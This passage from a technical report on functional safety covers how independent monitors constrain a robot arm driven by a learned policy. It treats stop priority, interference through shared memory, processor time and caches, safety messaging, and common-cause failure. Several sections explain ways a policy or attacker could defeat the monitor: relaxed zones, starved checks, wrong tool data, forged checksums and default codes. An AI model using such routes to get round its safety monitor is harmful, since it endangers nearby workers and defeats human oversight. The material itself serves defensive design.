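| Dual Check Safety | Two processors in the robot controller | Motor sensors, zero positions, robot dimensions, probably the main board |
| Drive-based monitoring | In or attached to each drive | Encoder, drive electronics, usually the power supply |

### The safety bag

IEC 61508-7, which catalogues techniques, describes a close match for the motion monitor called a "safety bag". This is an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification from the main computer's. It is meant to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, but "not necessarily correct". The bag monitors the main computer continuously, and its hardware and software should meet the appropriate SIL. If the system approaches a hazardous state, either the bag or the main computer may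 return it to a safe one.

The monitor's specification differs from the policy's, so it protects against mistakes in the policy's specification. The policy's task is to put brackets in the left-hand tray, while the monitor's specification contains the walls of a box and a speed limit of 250 mm/s. If an engineer trains the policy with the wrong tray, the arm sorts the brackets wrongly but still stays inside the box. A mistake in the box's coordinates would defeat the monitor but would not make the policy misbehave.

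Two identical processors that compare results are redundant but not diverse. IEC associates redundancy mainly with detecting hardware faults, and diversity with detecting software faults. Suppose both processors run a speed routine written for positions that arrive every 10 ms, but the positions actually arrive every 5 ms. When the tool moves at 400 mm/s, it travels 2 mm between readings, and both processors calculate 200 mm/s. Because the results match, the arm keeps moving at well over the limit. A second copy of the policy would also fail as a check, because the same weights and camera images would normally produce the same lunge.

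A safety bag with one processor can fail because of one cracked solder joint. Robot monitors therefore often use a separate specification to guard against faults in the task controller and two processors to guard against faults in the monitor's hardware. If such a monitor is a card inside the main computer, it is less clear whether it meets the "independent computer" part of the definition of a safety bag.

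### Priority of the stop command

The monitor's stop has to override every motion command. Wiring the stop through a contactor and safe torque off (STO) inputs ensures this, because no message from the task controller can restore torque while either path is off. The task controller could still undermine the stop if it were able to delay, mask or reset it.

A category 1 stop can be delayed because the motion software usually controls the braking. FANUC's *Dual Check Safety* (2019) offers a choice between stopping immediately and decelerating before the servo power goes off. An ABB robot in a category 1 stop follows its programmed path while it slows down. SafeMove monitors the deceleration and switches to a category 0 stop if the robot slows down too gradually, or after one second regardless. Without the deceleration check, a tool could continue at 250 mm/s for the whole second and travel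 250 mm, compared with 18 mm in the earlier example.

Braking along the planned path also requires that the path already exist. ABB disables category 1 stops during one form of manual control for this reason. A policy that produces a new target every 50 ms has a similar problem, because it may not yet have generated the targets the arm would follow while braking. Either the robot's own software then has to plan the deceleration, or the integrator has to accept the rougher category 0 stop.

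To prevent masking, manufacturers restrict who or what can switch the monitor off or change its limits. SafeMove's monitoring functions can be permanently active or switched through safety-rated inputs. FANUC requires a person to enter a four-digit code before new limits take effect, and warns owners to change the default code, 1111.

An integrator can still accidentally give the task controller some influence over the safety monitor. ABB lets integrators define zones in which SafeMove accepts a larger difference between target and measured position, for example during grinding. If the integrator does not also require an activation signal, the task controller can relax the check just by moving the arm into the zone. ABB says people must not enter these zones.

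A person must deliberately reset the stop. After a speed violation, ABB requires someone to press the motors-on button. After a position violation, the operator has to switch to manual mode and move the arm back to a permitted position. If software could reset the stop, a faulty policy might restart the arm repeatedly. If the arm moved 5 mm after each restart before the monitor stopped it, 60 restarts would take the tool 300 mm into the forbidden zone.

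### Separate or integrated safety controllers

Manufacturers disagree about how much physical separation a monitor needs. In the traditional arrangement, described in Texas Instruments' *Dual external safety controllers* (2022), an application processor runs the robot while two other devices check it, each with its own data, clock and power paths. Texas Instruments' *Dual integrated safety controllers* (2022) describes the opposite extreme, with one safety channel inside the robot's main processor and the other inside the communication processor. The company sells chips for such designs and presents both as ways to tolerate a single fault.

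Separating the channels removes some shared causes of failure and makes the rest easier to find. For the early SafeMove board, an analyst could start with the measurement, network and power cables. In an integrated controller, the analyst also has to examine memory, clocks, internal power rails and the software that manages them. If the case for independence is weak, IEC's rule for mixed equipment makes everything in the controller safety-related, which is expensive. Designers of integrated controllers therefore try to show independence by partitioning safety functions from ordinary ones, sometimes on a single chip.

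It also becomes harder to maintain the task controller and the safety monitor separately. ABB warns that safety configurations created for an older main computer, the DSQC1029, do not load on the DSQC1095.

Integration makes the stop faster. SafeMove issues a stop command within 4 ms of its own monitoring function triggering, but a stop signal from an external device can take up to 24 ms over ordinary wiring, or up to 10 ms plus the network's cycle time over a safety network. In the 20 ms difference between the internal stop and the wired one, the robot travels 5 mm at 250 mm/s and 40 mm at 2 m/s. An external monitor also needs time to detect the violation before it sends the signal. These distances are small compared with the braking distance of a heavy arm, but they can matter in a tight cell.

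Cost is another argument for integration. ABB points out that safety connections inside the robot controller can replace a stand-alone safety controller and its cabinet, and Texas Instruments cites savings in circuit-board space and components. These companies all sell integrated products, and saving hardware does not show that the motion monitor is independent of the task controller.

The case for better diagnostics is stronger. An external monitor with only its own encoders does not receive the target positions that the motion software sends to the drives. SafeMove does, so it can detect a drive that fails to follow its target before the arm exceeds any limit. On one collaborative robot, it also compares measured joint torques with a model to verify which object the gripper is holding. These diagnostics make the monitor more dependent on data from motion control, and an incorrect payload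 setting can distort the torque comparison.

Information can also flow safely from the monitor to the task controller. ABB's SafeMove Assistant reads the safety limits and makes the path planner keep to 96% of the speed limit by default, or 240 mm/s on the example arm. The Assistant is not a safety function, and if it fails, SafeMove still stops the robot. It reduces the number of demands on the monitor without giving the planner any control over it. ABB warns that the Assistant does not account for lower-level path corrections, such as those from Externally Guided Motion, an interface that lets an outside computer steer the arm. A learned policy connected this way may therefore trigger more stops.

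For the bracket-sorting arm, the most important physical boundary may be the one between the robot controller and the separate computer that runs the policy on its own graphics processor. An integrated monitor such as SafeMove or Dual Check Safety runs in the robot controller. The manufacturer's motion software is closer to the monitor than the policy is, but it is conventional code that engineers can inspect, and the manufacturer tests it together with the monitor. Moving the policy into the robot controller to eliminate the separate computer would remove that boundary. The integrator would then need evidence that the policy could not disturb the monitor through shared memory, processor time or power.

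## Freedom from interference on shared computers, networks and data

If an integrator removes the separate policy computer and runs the learned policy, the motion software and the monitor on one chip, the policy can disturb the monitor through shared resources, even without sending it a message. Standards require freedom from interference in this case, but their definitions of it differ slightly.

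### Definitions in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508-3

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, but it also matters to robot makers because they use many chips and operating systems designed for cars. Its 2011 edition defines freedom from interference as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could break a safety requirement. The 2018 edition (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*) defines a cascading failure as the failure of one element, from a root cause inside or outside it, that then causes another element to fail. It classes common-cause failures as dependent failures that are not cascading.

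A cascading failure violates freedom from interference, as when the policy writes past the end of its own memory and changes the monitor's speed limit from 250 to 2,500 mm/s. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* points out that common-cause failures do not affect freedom from interference. A supplier can therefore correctly claim it for a chip that overheats when its fan stops, even if the heat makes both the policy and the monitor miscalculate.

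In *A question about ISO26262*, Haworth (2017), who develops operating systems for the car-software company Elektrobit, found a gap in the standard's definition of cascading failure. The standard defines a failure as the end of an element's ability to perform its function as required, but an element can perform its own function correctly and still make another one fail. For example, a larger policy might sort brackets correctly while using the memory so heavily that the monitor's results arrive late. Under a literal reading, this is not a cascading failure, because the policy has not failed. The gap remains in the 2018 wording, which still starts from the failure of an element.

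IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, avoids this problem in its Annex F, which gives guidance on non-interference between programs on a single computer. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) quotes the annex's two conditions. Spatial independence means one element must not change the data another element uses. Temporal independence means one element must not make another malfunction by taking too much processor time or by locking a shared resource. Neither condition depends on the disturbing element having failed, so both apply even to a policy that is working perfectly.

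The annex is informative, so a designer may use other techniques. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors, accepts evidence of complete independence or evidence that the design controls any violation of it. The monitor may therefore miss its scheduled processor time, provided the arm then stops.

### Overwritten memory

Programs on a large processor use virtual addresses, which a memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical ones. If the policy tries to write outside the memory the operating system has given it, the MMU blocks the write and raises an alarm. Small processors often have a simpler memory protection unit (MPU). ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, describes MPU protection as typically required at the two highest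 of the four automotive integrity levels.

However, some devices, such as cameras and graphics processors, bypass the MMU and use direct memory access (DMA) to move large amounts of data quickly. ELISA's *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, a draft catalogue from a project on the use of Linux in safety-related systems, warns that a faulty driver can make such a device write to the wrong address. Without extra hardware, the resulting corruption is practically impossible to detect. An input–output MMU, which checks the addresses that devices use, can block these writes.

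The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is harder to contain. Any part of it can write to any kernel memory that lacks write protection, and the kernel's address map also includes the memory of ordinary programs. The kernel may therefore be able to change data that the monitor program can only read. A bug in the graphics driver could change the speed limit, and an input–output MMU would not stop the write because it comes from the processor.

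Testing does not reliably find these bugs. In one of ELISA's examples, a program writes past the end of a buffer, but the next bytes are unused padding, so nobody notices. Then a new build rearranges the variables, and the same bug overwrites data that the system needs. A retrained policy with larger buffers could shift the memory layout in the same way, even if no engineer changed the monitor.

Software can detect some overwrites without an MPU. ZVEI describes storing a second copy of each value with every bit inverted. In 16 bits, a limit of 250 is 0000000011111010, and the inverted copy is 1111111100000101. If a stray write changes the limit to 2,500, the two no longer match and the monitor can stop the arm. But the comparison has to happen before the wrong value causes harm, and it doesn't protect against a stray write to the comparison code itself.

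### Starved processor time

The monitor also has to finish its calculation on time. Suppose it runs every 10 ms and needs 2 ms. If it shares a processor core with the policy and the policy has priority, one long calculation by the policy can postpone the next check indefinitely.

Fixed time partitions prevent this. The scheduler might reserve the first 3 ms of every 10 ms for the monitor and give the policy the other 7 ms. When the policy's time is up, the scheduler suspends it, whatever it is doing. The monitor's spare millisecond goes unused in every cycle, which is partly why *Checkpoints and Temporal Separation* (2017), a white paper from the safety operating system vendor WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, calls this model relatively inefficient.

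The paper's cheaper alternative is a software timer that checks whether a task reaches each checkpoint within a set interval, for example between 45 and 55 time units after the last one. The timer detects a late task but does not give it more processor time. This may be enough for the example arm, since a late check can trigger a stop, but a policy that keeps the processor busy would then cause many unnecessary stops.

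A time partition protects the monitor only if it is at least as long as the monitor's worst-case execution time, the longest its calculation can take. On a chip with several cores, that time depends partly on what the other cores are doing.

### Contention for cache and memory bandwidth

An integrator could give the monitor its own core. WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems treats this as the same as using a separate processor when demonstrating separation in time. But the cores on a chip usually share the main memory, the connections to it and some of the cache (the fast memory that holds recently used data). Measurements made for the US Federal Aviation Administration show that this sharing matters.

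In *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems* (2017), Mutuel, Jean and colleagues tested a four-core processor that several avionics companies favour. One core ran the software under test while the other three sent a heavy stream of requests to the same memory controller. A simple routine that read a block of memory took up to three times as long as it did alone. A cockpit application that combines data from several sources took nearly four times as long, which cancels out the benefit of having four cores. Mutuel and colleagues also cite a slowdown by a factor of 20 on an eight-core processor from the same series.

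No component was faulty in these tests. According to the researchers, a chip manufacturer regards such interference as a performance bottleneck, while an avionics manufacturer has to treat it as dysfunctional behaviour.

If the monitor's 2 ms calculation took four times as long, it would still finish in 8 ms, within the 10 ms cycle on its own core. If it took 20 times as long, it would need 40 ms, and the extra 38 ms of reaction time would increase the stopping distance in the earlier lunge example from 18 mm to about 52 mm.

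*Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2021) reports a worse case from a customer's project. When engineers ran a program that stressed the cache on one core of an eight-core processor, the entire operating system stalled until they stopped the program. VanderLeest and Thompson work for Rapita, which sells tools for this kind of testing. They also explain why testing a program alone can give misleading results. A monitor that fits entirely in the shared cache may never need main memory during the test. A policy running on another core can push the monitor's data out of the cache, and the monitor then has to compete for main memory.

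Exhaustive testing is impractical. Mutuel and colleagues give a formula for the number of ways in which components can compete:

N = (1 + t)ᶜ × (1 + t²)ᵈ − 1

Here c is the number of cores, d is the number of DMA engines, and t is the number of memories and devices that they can address. Each core is either idle or using one of the t targets. Each DMA engine is either idle or copying from one target to another, which gives t² possibilities. The formula subtracts the one case in which everything is idle.

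A chip with one DMA engine and four targets has 424 combinations with two cores, 10,624 with four and 6,640,624 with eight. At one second per combination, testing the eight-core chip would take 77 days, and each combination would still need tests with different access patterns. Engineers can reduce the number of combinations to test by restricting which devices each core may use and by testing only one of several equivalent combinations.

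They can also limit the contention itself. The operating system can reserve part of the cache for the monitor, or give every other core a budget of memory accesses and suspend any core that exceeds it. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) proposes dividing access to the shared connections into time slices, because programs in separate virtual partitions still affect each other's timing through caches, connections and memory.

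These measures work only on shared resources the engineers know about. Chip manufacturers often keep the design of the internal connections secret, and VanderLeest and Thompson point out that processors can contain undocumented resources. They therefore advise against requiring that all interference be bounded, because nobody could finish testing it. They suggest a requirement that covers the channels analysis has identified as significant, so the safety argument depends on the quality of that analysis.

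### Blocked interrupts

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor pause its current work to handle something urgent, such as a new encoder reading. Software that runs with high privileges can switch interrupts off and fail to switch them on again. A faulty camera could also send so many interrupts that the processor has no time left to handle the ones the monitor needs.

ZVEI recommends giving safety-related interrupts higher priority, regularly checking that they are still enabled, and monitoring how often other interrupts arrive. The check is itself software, so it can also fail if something keeps it from getting processor time.

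ELISA identifies a further weakness where devices share an interrupt controller. A timeout exposes the loss of a signal that should arrive every millisecond, but it can't expose the loss of one sent only when something goes wrong, because long silences are normal for that signal. A gate switch that sends an interrupt only when a worker opens the gate has this problem. A designer can avoid it by having the switch report "closed" continuously and having the arm stop when the reports cease.

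### Hypervisors and separate safety cores

Linux can limit programs with control groups, which cap processor and memory use, and SELinux, which restricts what programs may access. ELISA warns that such mechanisms bring risks as well as benefits. They are large pieces of kernel code that are not qualified for safety by default, and a misbehaving program makes them run more often. A control policy that rapidly opens and closes files would run this code frequently inside the kernel, where any bug can reach the monitor's memory.

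A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating systems that gives each one a virtual machine. The policy could run on Linux in one virtual machine and the monitor on a small safety operating system in another. A partitioning hypervisor, the kind that Cesarano and colleagues studied, gives each virtual machine a fixed share of memory and processor time and lets them communicate only through channels the designer has defined. This kind of hypervisor is much smaller than Linux, so it is easier to qualify.

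A hypervisor can itself cause interference, because a mistake in it can affect every virtual machine. ZVEI's guideline requires developers to build any separating mechanism to the highest integrity level of the functions it protects. Cesarano and colleagues find that the standards specify what isolation must achieve but give evaluators little precise guidance on what to test. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can fill some of this gap but is expensive.

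A separate safety core with its own memory is a stronger barrier, since the policy cannot take its processor time or fill its cache. Some chips already combine both kinds of core, such as one VanderLeest and Thompson describe with four application cores and two real-time cores. A monitor on a real-time core can still be late if it fetches data from the shared main memory. If Linux loads the safety core's program at start-up, a Linux fault can also corrupt the monitor before its first check.

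### The Toyota throttle software

In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a case about software that performed both control and protective functions. Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry in 2007 when it sped up and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle.

Michael Barr, their software expert, testified about a task in the engine computer that the court called "Task X". According to Barr, Task X calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran many of the fail-safes meant to catch throttle faults. A single corrupted bit in the operating system's memory could stop the task while the rest of the software kept running. The throttle could then stay open, and the same event would disable those fail-safes. Barr also faulted the watchdog, a timer meant to reset a stalled computer, for failing to detect that the task had stopped.

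The car had a protection outside Task X, a check on a second chip. Vehicle tests showed that this check could cut engine power after Task X had stopped, but a driver who was already braking might first have to take her foot fully off the brake pedal, which few people would do in a speeding car. Accounts of the case sometimes imply that every protection was in Task X, but Barr's testimony did not go that far.

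Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash and argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. It pointed to a 2011 NASA study that found no electronic cause for large unintended throttle openings. NASA added that failing to find such a cause did not prove that one was impossible. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict.

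Nobody recovered a record of Task X failing in the crashed car, so the trial did not establish what happened on the road, but Barr's criticism of the design doesn't depend on that. If a robot's motion software and speed check ran in one task, anything that stopped the task would stop both, and memory protection wouldn't help because there would be no boundary between them.

### Safety messages on an untrusted network

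The monitor may also receive its data over a network that carries camera images and the policy's commands. Certifying every switch and cable driver would be expensive, so designers treat the network as a "black channel" and assume nothing about how well it works. Texas Instruments' *Freedom from Interference* (2023) explains that a safety protocol at each end makes all the checks, so uncertified network software can carry the messages.

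Suppose a safety-rated encoder sends the base joint's angle to the monitor every 4 ms. Each message includes a sequence number that increases by one each time, the encoder's identity code, and a checksum calculated from the rest of the message. The monitor recalculates the checksum and compares it with the one it received. It also expects a valid message within a time limit, say 12 ms. If a check fails, the monitor stops the arm.

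The 61508 Association's guide lists the errors a designer must consider, including deletion, insertion, reordering, corruption, delay and masquerade, in which an ordinary message is mistaken for a safety message. Each field in a safety message catches some of these errors.

| Protection | What the monitor checks | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | The number is one higher than the last | Lost, repeated, inserted or reordered messages |
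| Time limit | A valid message arrives in time | Delay, or a connection that has gone dead |
| Sender identity | The code belongs to the expected encoder | Messages from the wrong device, accidental masquerade |
| Checksum | The recalculated value matches | Altered data, including a damaged number or identity code |

A sequence number added by the encoder would also expose the frozen data discussed earlier for ABB's controller.

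A 32-bit checksum fails to detect about one in 2³², or 4.3 billion, randomly scrambled messages. If a bad cable scrambled one message a second and the monitor only discarded those it caught, it would accept wrong messages at a rate of 3,600 / 2³² = 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is most of the 10⁻⁶ per hour that PL d allows. Stopping the arm at the first bad message detected, and keeping it stopped until someone has repaired the cable, removes nearly all of the chances for a wrong message to be accepted.

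Slowly growing delays can also go undetected by a simple limit on the time between messages. Suppose the encoder sends a message every 4 ms, and a congested switch holds each one 0.1 ms longer than the last. The messages arrive every 4.1 ms, well within the limit, but after 2,000 of them the reported angle is 200 ms old. A tool moving at 250 mm/s is then 50 mm from its reported position. The monitor can detect this delay by sending the encoder a number and requiring it back within a fixed time.

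A black channel protects a message only between the two ends. If the planner calculates a wrong position and then adds a correct sequence number, identity and checksum, the message passes every check, so the protection has to begin at the sensor.

### Tool, payload and limit data

The policy can also defeat the monitor through the monitor's settings, without corrupting its memory or delaying its messages. The monitor needs data on which tool the arm is carrying, how heavy the load is, which zones are active and what limits apply. On many robots, the task program selects some of this data during normal operation.

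Suppose the arm can swap a 120 mm gripper for a 200 mm one, and the task program picks up the long gripper but leaves the short one selected. The monitor calculates the position of the tool tip as

p = p₀(q) + R(q)t

where p₀ is the position of the flange at the end of the arm, R describes which way the flange points, and t is the stored vector from the flange to the tip. The tool points straight at the forbidden zone, whose wall is 900 mm from the base. The encoders correctly place the flange at 760 mm. The monitor adds 120 mm and gets 880 mm, which is 20 mm outside the zone. The real tip is at 960 mm, 60 mm inside.

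Both of the monitor's processors use the same stored length, so their results match. The memory is intact, the messages are valid and each calculation is correct. If the motion planner uses the same tool data, it also calculates that the tip is outside and does not trigger a stop.

The speed check is wrong too. If only the wrist turns, the tip's speed is proportional to the tool's length. When the monitor calculates 250 mm/s, the real tip is moving at 250 × 200 / 120 = 417 mm/s.

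A test in one posture may not reveal the mistake. The position error is always 80 mm long, but its direction changes with the wrist's orientation. If the tool makes an angle θ with the direction to the wall, the error towards the wall is 80 × cos θ mm, which is 40 mm at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. A technician who checks the zone with the gripper parallel to the wall will therefore see the arm stop in the right place.

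If the stored payload is lower than the actual one, the arm travels farther than calculated before it stops. Suppose the arm's moving parts behave like a 20 kg mass and the stored payload is 2 kg, but the gripper holds 8 kg. The total mass is then 28 kg instead of 22 kg. With the same braking force, stopping distance is proportional to mass, so it grows by 27%. An arm that should brake from 2 m/s in 400 mm would need about 510 mm.

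A checksum on the stored settings can show whether they have changed since someone approved them, but not whether the approved value was right or the program has selected the right one of two approved tools. Coded contacts in the tool changer, wired to safety-rated inputs, can identify the attached tool without involving the task program.

Another solution is to let the task program tighten the limits but never loosen them. The monitor can enforce the lower of its own speed limit and the one the program requests, and keep its own forbidden zones closed whatever the program selects. It can also treat the gripper as a solid line from the flange to the tip and always assume the 200 mm version. The longer line contains the shorter one, so the position check is safe for both grippers. However, up to 80 mm of space near the wall goes unused when the arm carries the short gripper.

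### Deliberate interference

All the calculations so far concern accidental failures. Cesarano and colleagues distinguish safety, which deals with such failures, from security, which deals with intentional attacks. An attacker can look for a combination of events that random faults would almost never produce.

Random damage has one chance in 4.3 billion of passing the black channel's checksum, but an attacker who knows the protocol can calculate the correct checksum for a false angle and pass every time. Preventing this requires either cryptographic authentication, in which the sender uses a secret key, or a network that the attacker can't reach. Memory contention can also be much worse when it is deliberate. VanderLeest and Thompson cite a study in which a finely tuned attack on a shared part of the cache slowed a program by a factor of 300, while Mutuel and colleagues measured a factor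 of three or four under a general heavy load.

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's network and tried to reprogram them with malware later named Triton. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down part of the plant. A physical key switch on the controllers could have blocked the new program, but someone had left it in the programming position.

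If the example arm's policy can only command motion, an attacker who takes it over gains little, because the safety argument already assumes that the policy may command anything. The danger comes from the computer that runs the policy, which probably has an internet connection for updates and may be on the same network as the tool for changing safety limits. An attacker who reaches that tool may need only an unchanged default code to alter the limits.

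From 20 January 2027, the EU's new machinery regulation requires manufacturers to design machinery so that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. Safety-related control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation.

### Robot computers that combine policy and safety

Chip makers are now promoting computers that run learned policies and safety functions together. In June 2026, Nvidia's head of robotics announced that the company was bringing its safety architecture for autonomous driving to robots, as Liang (2026) reported in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*. Nvidia's Orin chip, which many developers use to run policies, contains a "functional safety island", a group of processor cores with its own memory, clock and power supply. The company's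 IGX Orin industrial computer adds a safety microcontroller on the same circuit board. A monitor running on either the island or the microcontroller would avoid most of the contention described above, but would still need a protected route for the encoder data and the stop signal.

Other designs rely on software separation. Texas Instruments describes a camera-based driver-monitoring system on one of its processors, where a certified separation kernel keeps safety software and ordinary applications in different partitions. The company says developers can update the ordinary applications without recertifying the device. On a robot, the same separation would let an integrator retrain the policy every month without recertifying the monitor.

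Whether an integrator can replace the task controller's policy without retesting the monitor depends on how they dealt with each route of interference. Memory protection still works with a new policy because the MMU blocks forbidden writes from any program. Timing measurements may not remain valid. If engineers measured the monitor's worst-case time while the old policy was running, a new policy with twice as many weights may use the memory more heavily and invalidate the result. The integrator would then have to measure again, unless the chip enforces a fixed limit on the policy's memory use and the engineers tested the monitor with memory use at that limit.

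## Common-cause failure and how it is estimated

Freedom from interference does not rule out common-cause failures, such as a voltage surge that destroys both of the monitor's processors. Most methods for estimating how often these failures happen apply to two channels of the same safety system.

### Root causes and coupling factors

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several items.

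Suppose oily mist from a nearby milling machine gets into the robot's cabinet and corrodes the connectors on both processors' circuit boards. The mist is the root cause, and the shared cabinet is the coupling factor. Or suppose a technician enters 120 mm for a tool that is 200 mm long. The typing mistake is the root cause, and the coupling factor is the settings file that both processors load.

A coupling factor does no harm by itself, and two boards can share a clean, dry cabinet for years without a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, advise engineers to search for coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, location, procedures or maintenance staff.

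Engineers can remove the root cause by sealing the cabinet, which would help even a monitor with only one processor. Or they can remove the coupling factor by moving one board to another cabinet. The mist can then still disable the board in the original cabinet, but the other board can stop the arm.

A shared cause can make the two boards fail at different times. A surge destroys both at once, but mist might disable one in March and the other in June. If a self-test finds the first failure, the monitor can stop the arm before the second board fails. Self-tests therefore give some protection against slow shared causes, but very little against sudden ones.

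### The beta-factor model

The most widely used model dates from the nuclear industry of the mid-1970s. Besides the rate of dangerous failures in each of two similar channels, λ, it needs only the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of those failures that also affect the other channel. The model splits λ into a shared part, βλ, and an independent part, (1 − β)λ.

Shared failures disable both channels at a rate of βλ. Independent failures disable both only if each channel fails before a test reveals the first fault. If tests take place every T hours, the probability that one channel fails between tests is about (1 − β)λT, and the probability that both do is the square of this. Dividing by T gives an hourly rate, and adding the shared part gives

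PFH ≈ βλ + [(1 − β)λ]²T

The approximation holds when λT is small and the tests find every fault.

Suppose each channel has one dangerous failure in a million hours and the test interval is a year, or 8,760 hours.

| Beta factor | Shared causes, per hour | Independent failures, per hour | Total | Matching PL band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
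| 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | d |

With a beta factor (β) of 2%, shared causes account for about 70% of the total. They account for most of it whenever β exceeds about 0.9%, so the second channel's benefit depends mainly on β, which engineers rarely measure. Raising β from 2% to 10% moves the result out of the PL e band.

More frequent testing has little effect on the total. If the monitor tested itself every day instead of every year, the independent part would fall from 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, but the shared part would remain 2 × 10⁻⁸. A third identical channel would not reduce the shared part either, because in this model a shared cause disables every channel. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared part is therefore the same however many channels must agree. In practice, a shared cause may disable only two of three channels, and some later models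 include this case.

### The checklist in ISO 13849-1

Engineers seldom have enough failure records to calculate β, so the standards let them judge a design by its precautions. Annex F of ISO 13849-1 gives points for eight measures. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* reproduce the list, which has a maximum of 100 points and a pass mark of 65. A partially implemented measure earns no points. The result is a pass or a fail, with no estimate of β.

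The scores below assume the following about the example arm's monitor. The two processors are identical and run the same program, but they have separate boards and cables. The wires to the contactor and the STO inputs run through the same duct. The manufacturer has protected the equipment against overvoltage, analysed its failure modes, and tested it for electromagnetic immunity, heat, vibration and humidity. It has trained its designers in common-cause failure, but nobody has trained the technicians who maintain the arm.

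| Measure | Points available | Two processors | Contactor and STO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of signal paths | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overcurrent and similar | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure analysis used in the design | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Training in common causes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
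| Electromagnetic immunity | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Immunity to heat, vibration, humidity and similar | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **75** |

Both pairs pass the checklist. The contactor and safe torque off (STO) get the diversity points because the contactor is a mechanical switch and STO blocks electronic pulses. The encoders are not scored because each joint has only one, with no second channel to compare it with.

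The scoring oddly gives electromagnetic immunity more weight than either separation or diversity. Without evidence of immunity, both pairs would fail, with 45 and 50 points. Yet a pair of channels with neither separation nor diversity can still pass if the designer takes all the other measures, which total exactly 65 points.

The 2023 edition keeps the checklist but explains the measures in more detail. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an article by the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, designers usually assess each subsystem separately, as in the table above. They must also document an engineering assessment that accounts for foreseeable faults and misuse. DGUV mentions no change to the points or the pass mark. The 2015 edition is still in use. According to IBF Solutions, its presumption of conformity in the EU ends on 15 May 2027, although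 the whole list of standards under the Machinery Directive lapses that January.

A new annex in the 2023 edition also offers several ways to show electromagnetic immunity. One replaces immunity tests with another points system, which covers 23 measures such as shielding and filters. A two-channel system needs 280 points. Nix (2023), in *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you*, objects that DGUV developed this method without any supporting peer-reviewed publications or filed trial data. A designer who uses it to claim the item worth the most points in the common-cause checklist makes that checklist's untested score depend on a second untested score.

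### The questionnaire in IEC 61508-6

Annex D of IEC 61508-6 does produce a value for β. It contains 37 yes-or-no questions:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Separation | 5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 |
| Complexity, design and experience | 6 |
| Analysis and feedback from failures | 3 |
| Procedures and human interface | 8 |
| Competence and training | 2 |
| Control of the environment | 3 |
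| Environmental testing | 1 |

Each "yes" has two scores, X and Y. The designer adds all the scores together and looks up the total in a table. The table gives a beta factor of 0.5% to 5% for logic, such as the two processors, and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements, such as the contactor.

For failures that self-tests detect, the total is X(Z + 1) + Y, where Z depends on how often the tests run and how much they cover. Better tests therefore raise the total and lower the beta factor for these failures. This fits the idea that a self-test can catch a slow shared cause after the first channel fails.

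For the example's processors, the answer would be "yes" to the question about separate circuit boards, and "no" to those about different technologies and about different people maintaining each channel at different times. Even the worst possible score would give a beta factor of only 5%, the upper limit for logic. With the failure rate and yearly test used earlier, this corresponds to 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is still in the PL e band, so the limit matters more than the individual answers.

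Rausand and Lundteigen list several criticisms of the questionnaire. Even designers find many questions ambiguous, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". The standard doesn't explain the scores. It also gives a lot of credit for diversity, which some industries avoid because unfamiliar equipment can lead to maintenance errors. Improving one or two answers usually leaves β unchanged, so a designer gets no credit in the calculation for a change such as moving a cable.

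### Field data from Norwegian oil and gas facilities

The standards' scores come largely from expert judgement. To compare such estimates with operating experience, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study led by the research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. The notifications covered three to four years and equipment such as valves and gas detectors.

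The researchers met staff at each facility for three to five days and classified the failures one by one. They counted a common-cause event when several items of the same type failed for the same reason and the failures were discovered at about the same time, typically in the same test. Staff had not recorded many of these events as common-cause failures. The study covered only dangerous failures that automatic self-tests had missed.

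| Equipment | Dangerous failures | Failures in common-cause events | β in 2013 handbook | β suggested by the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
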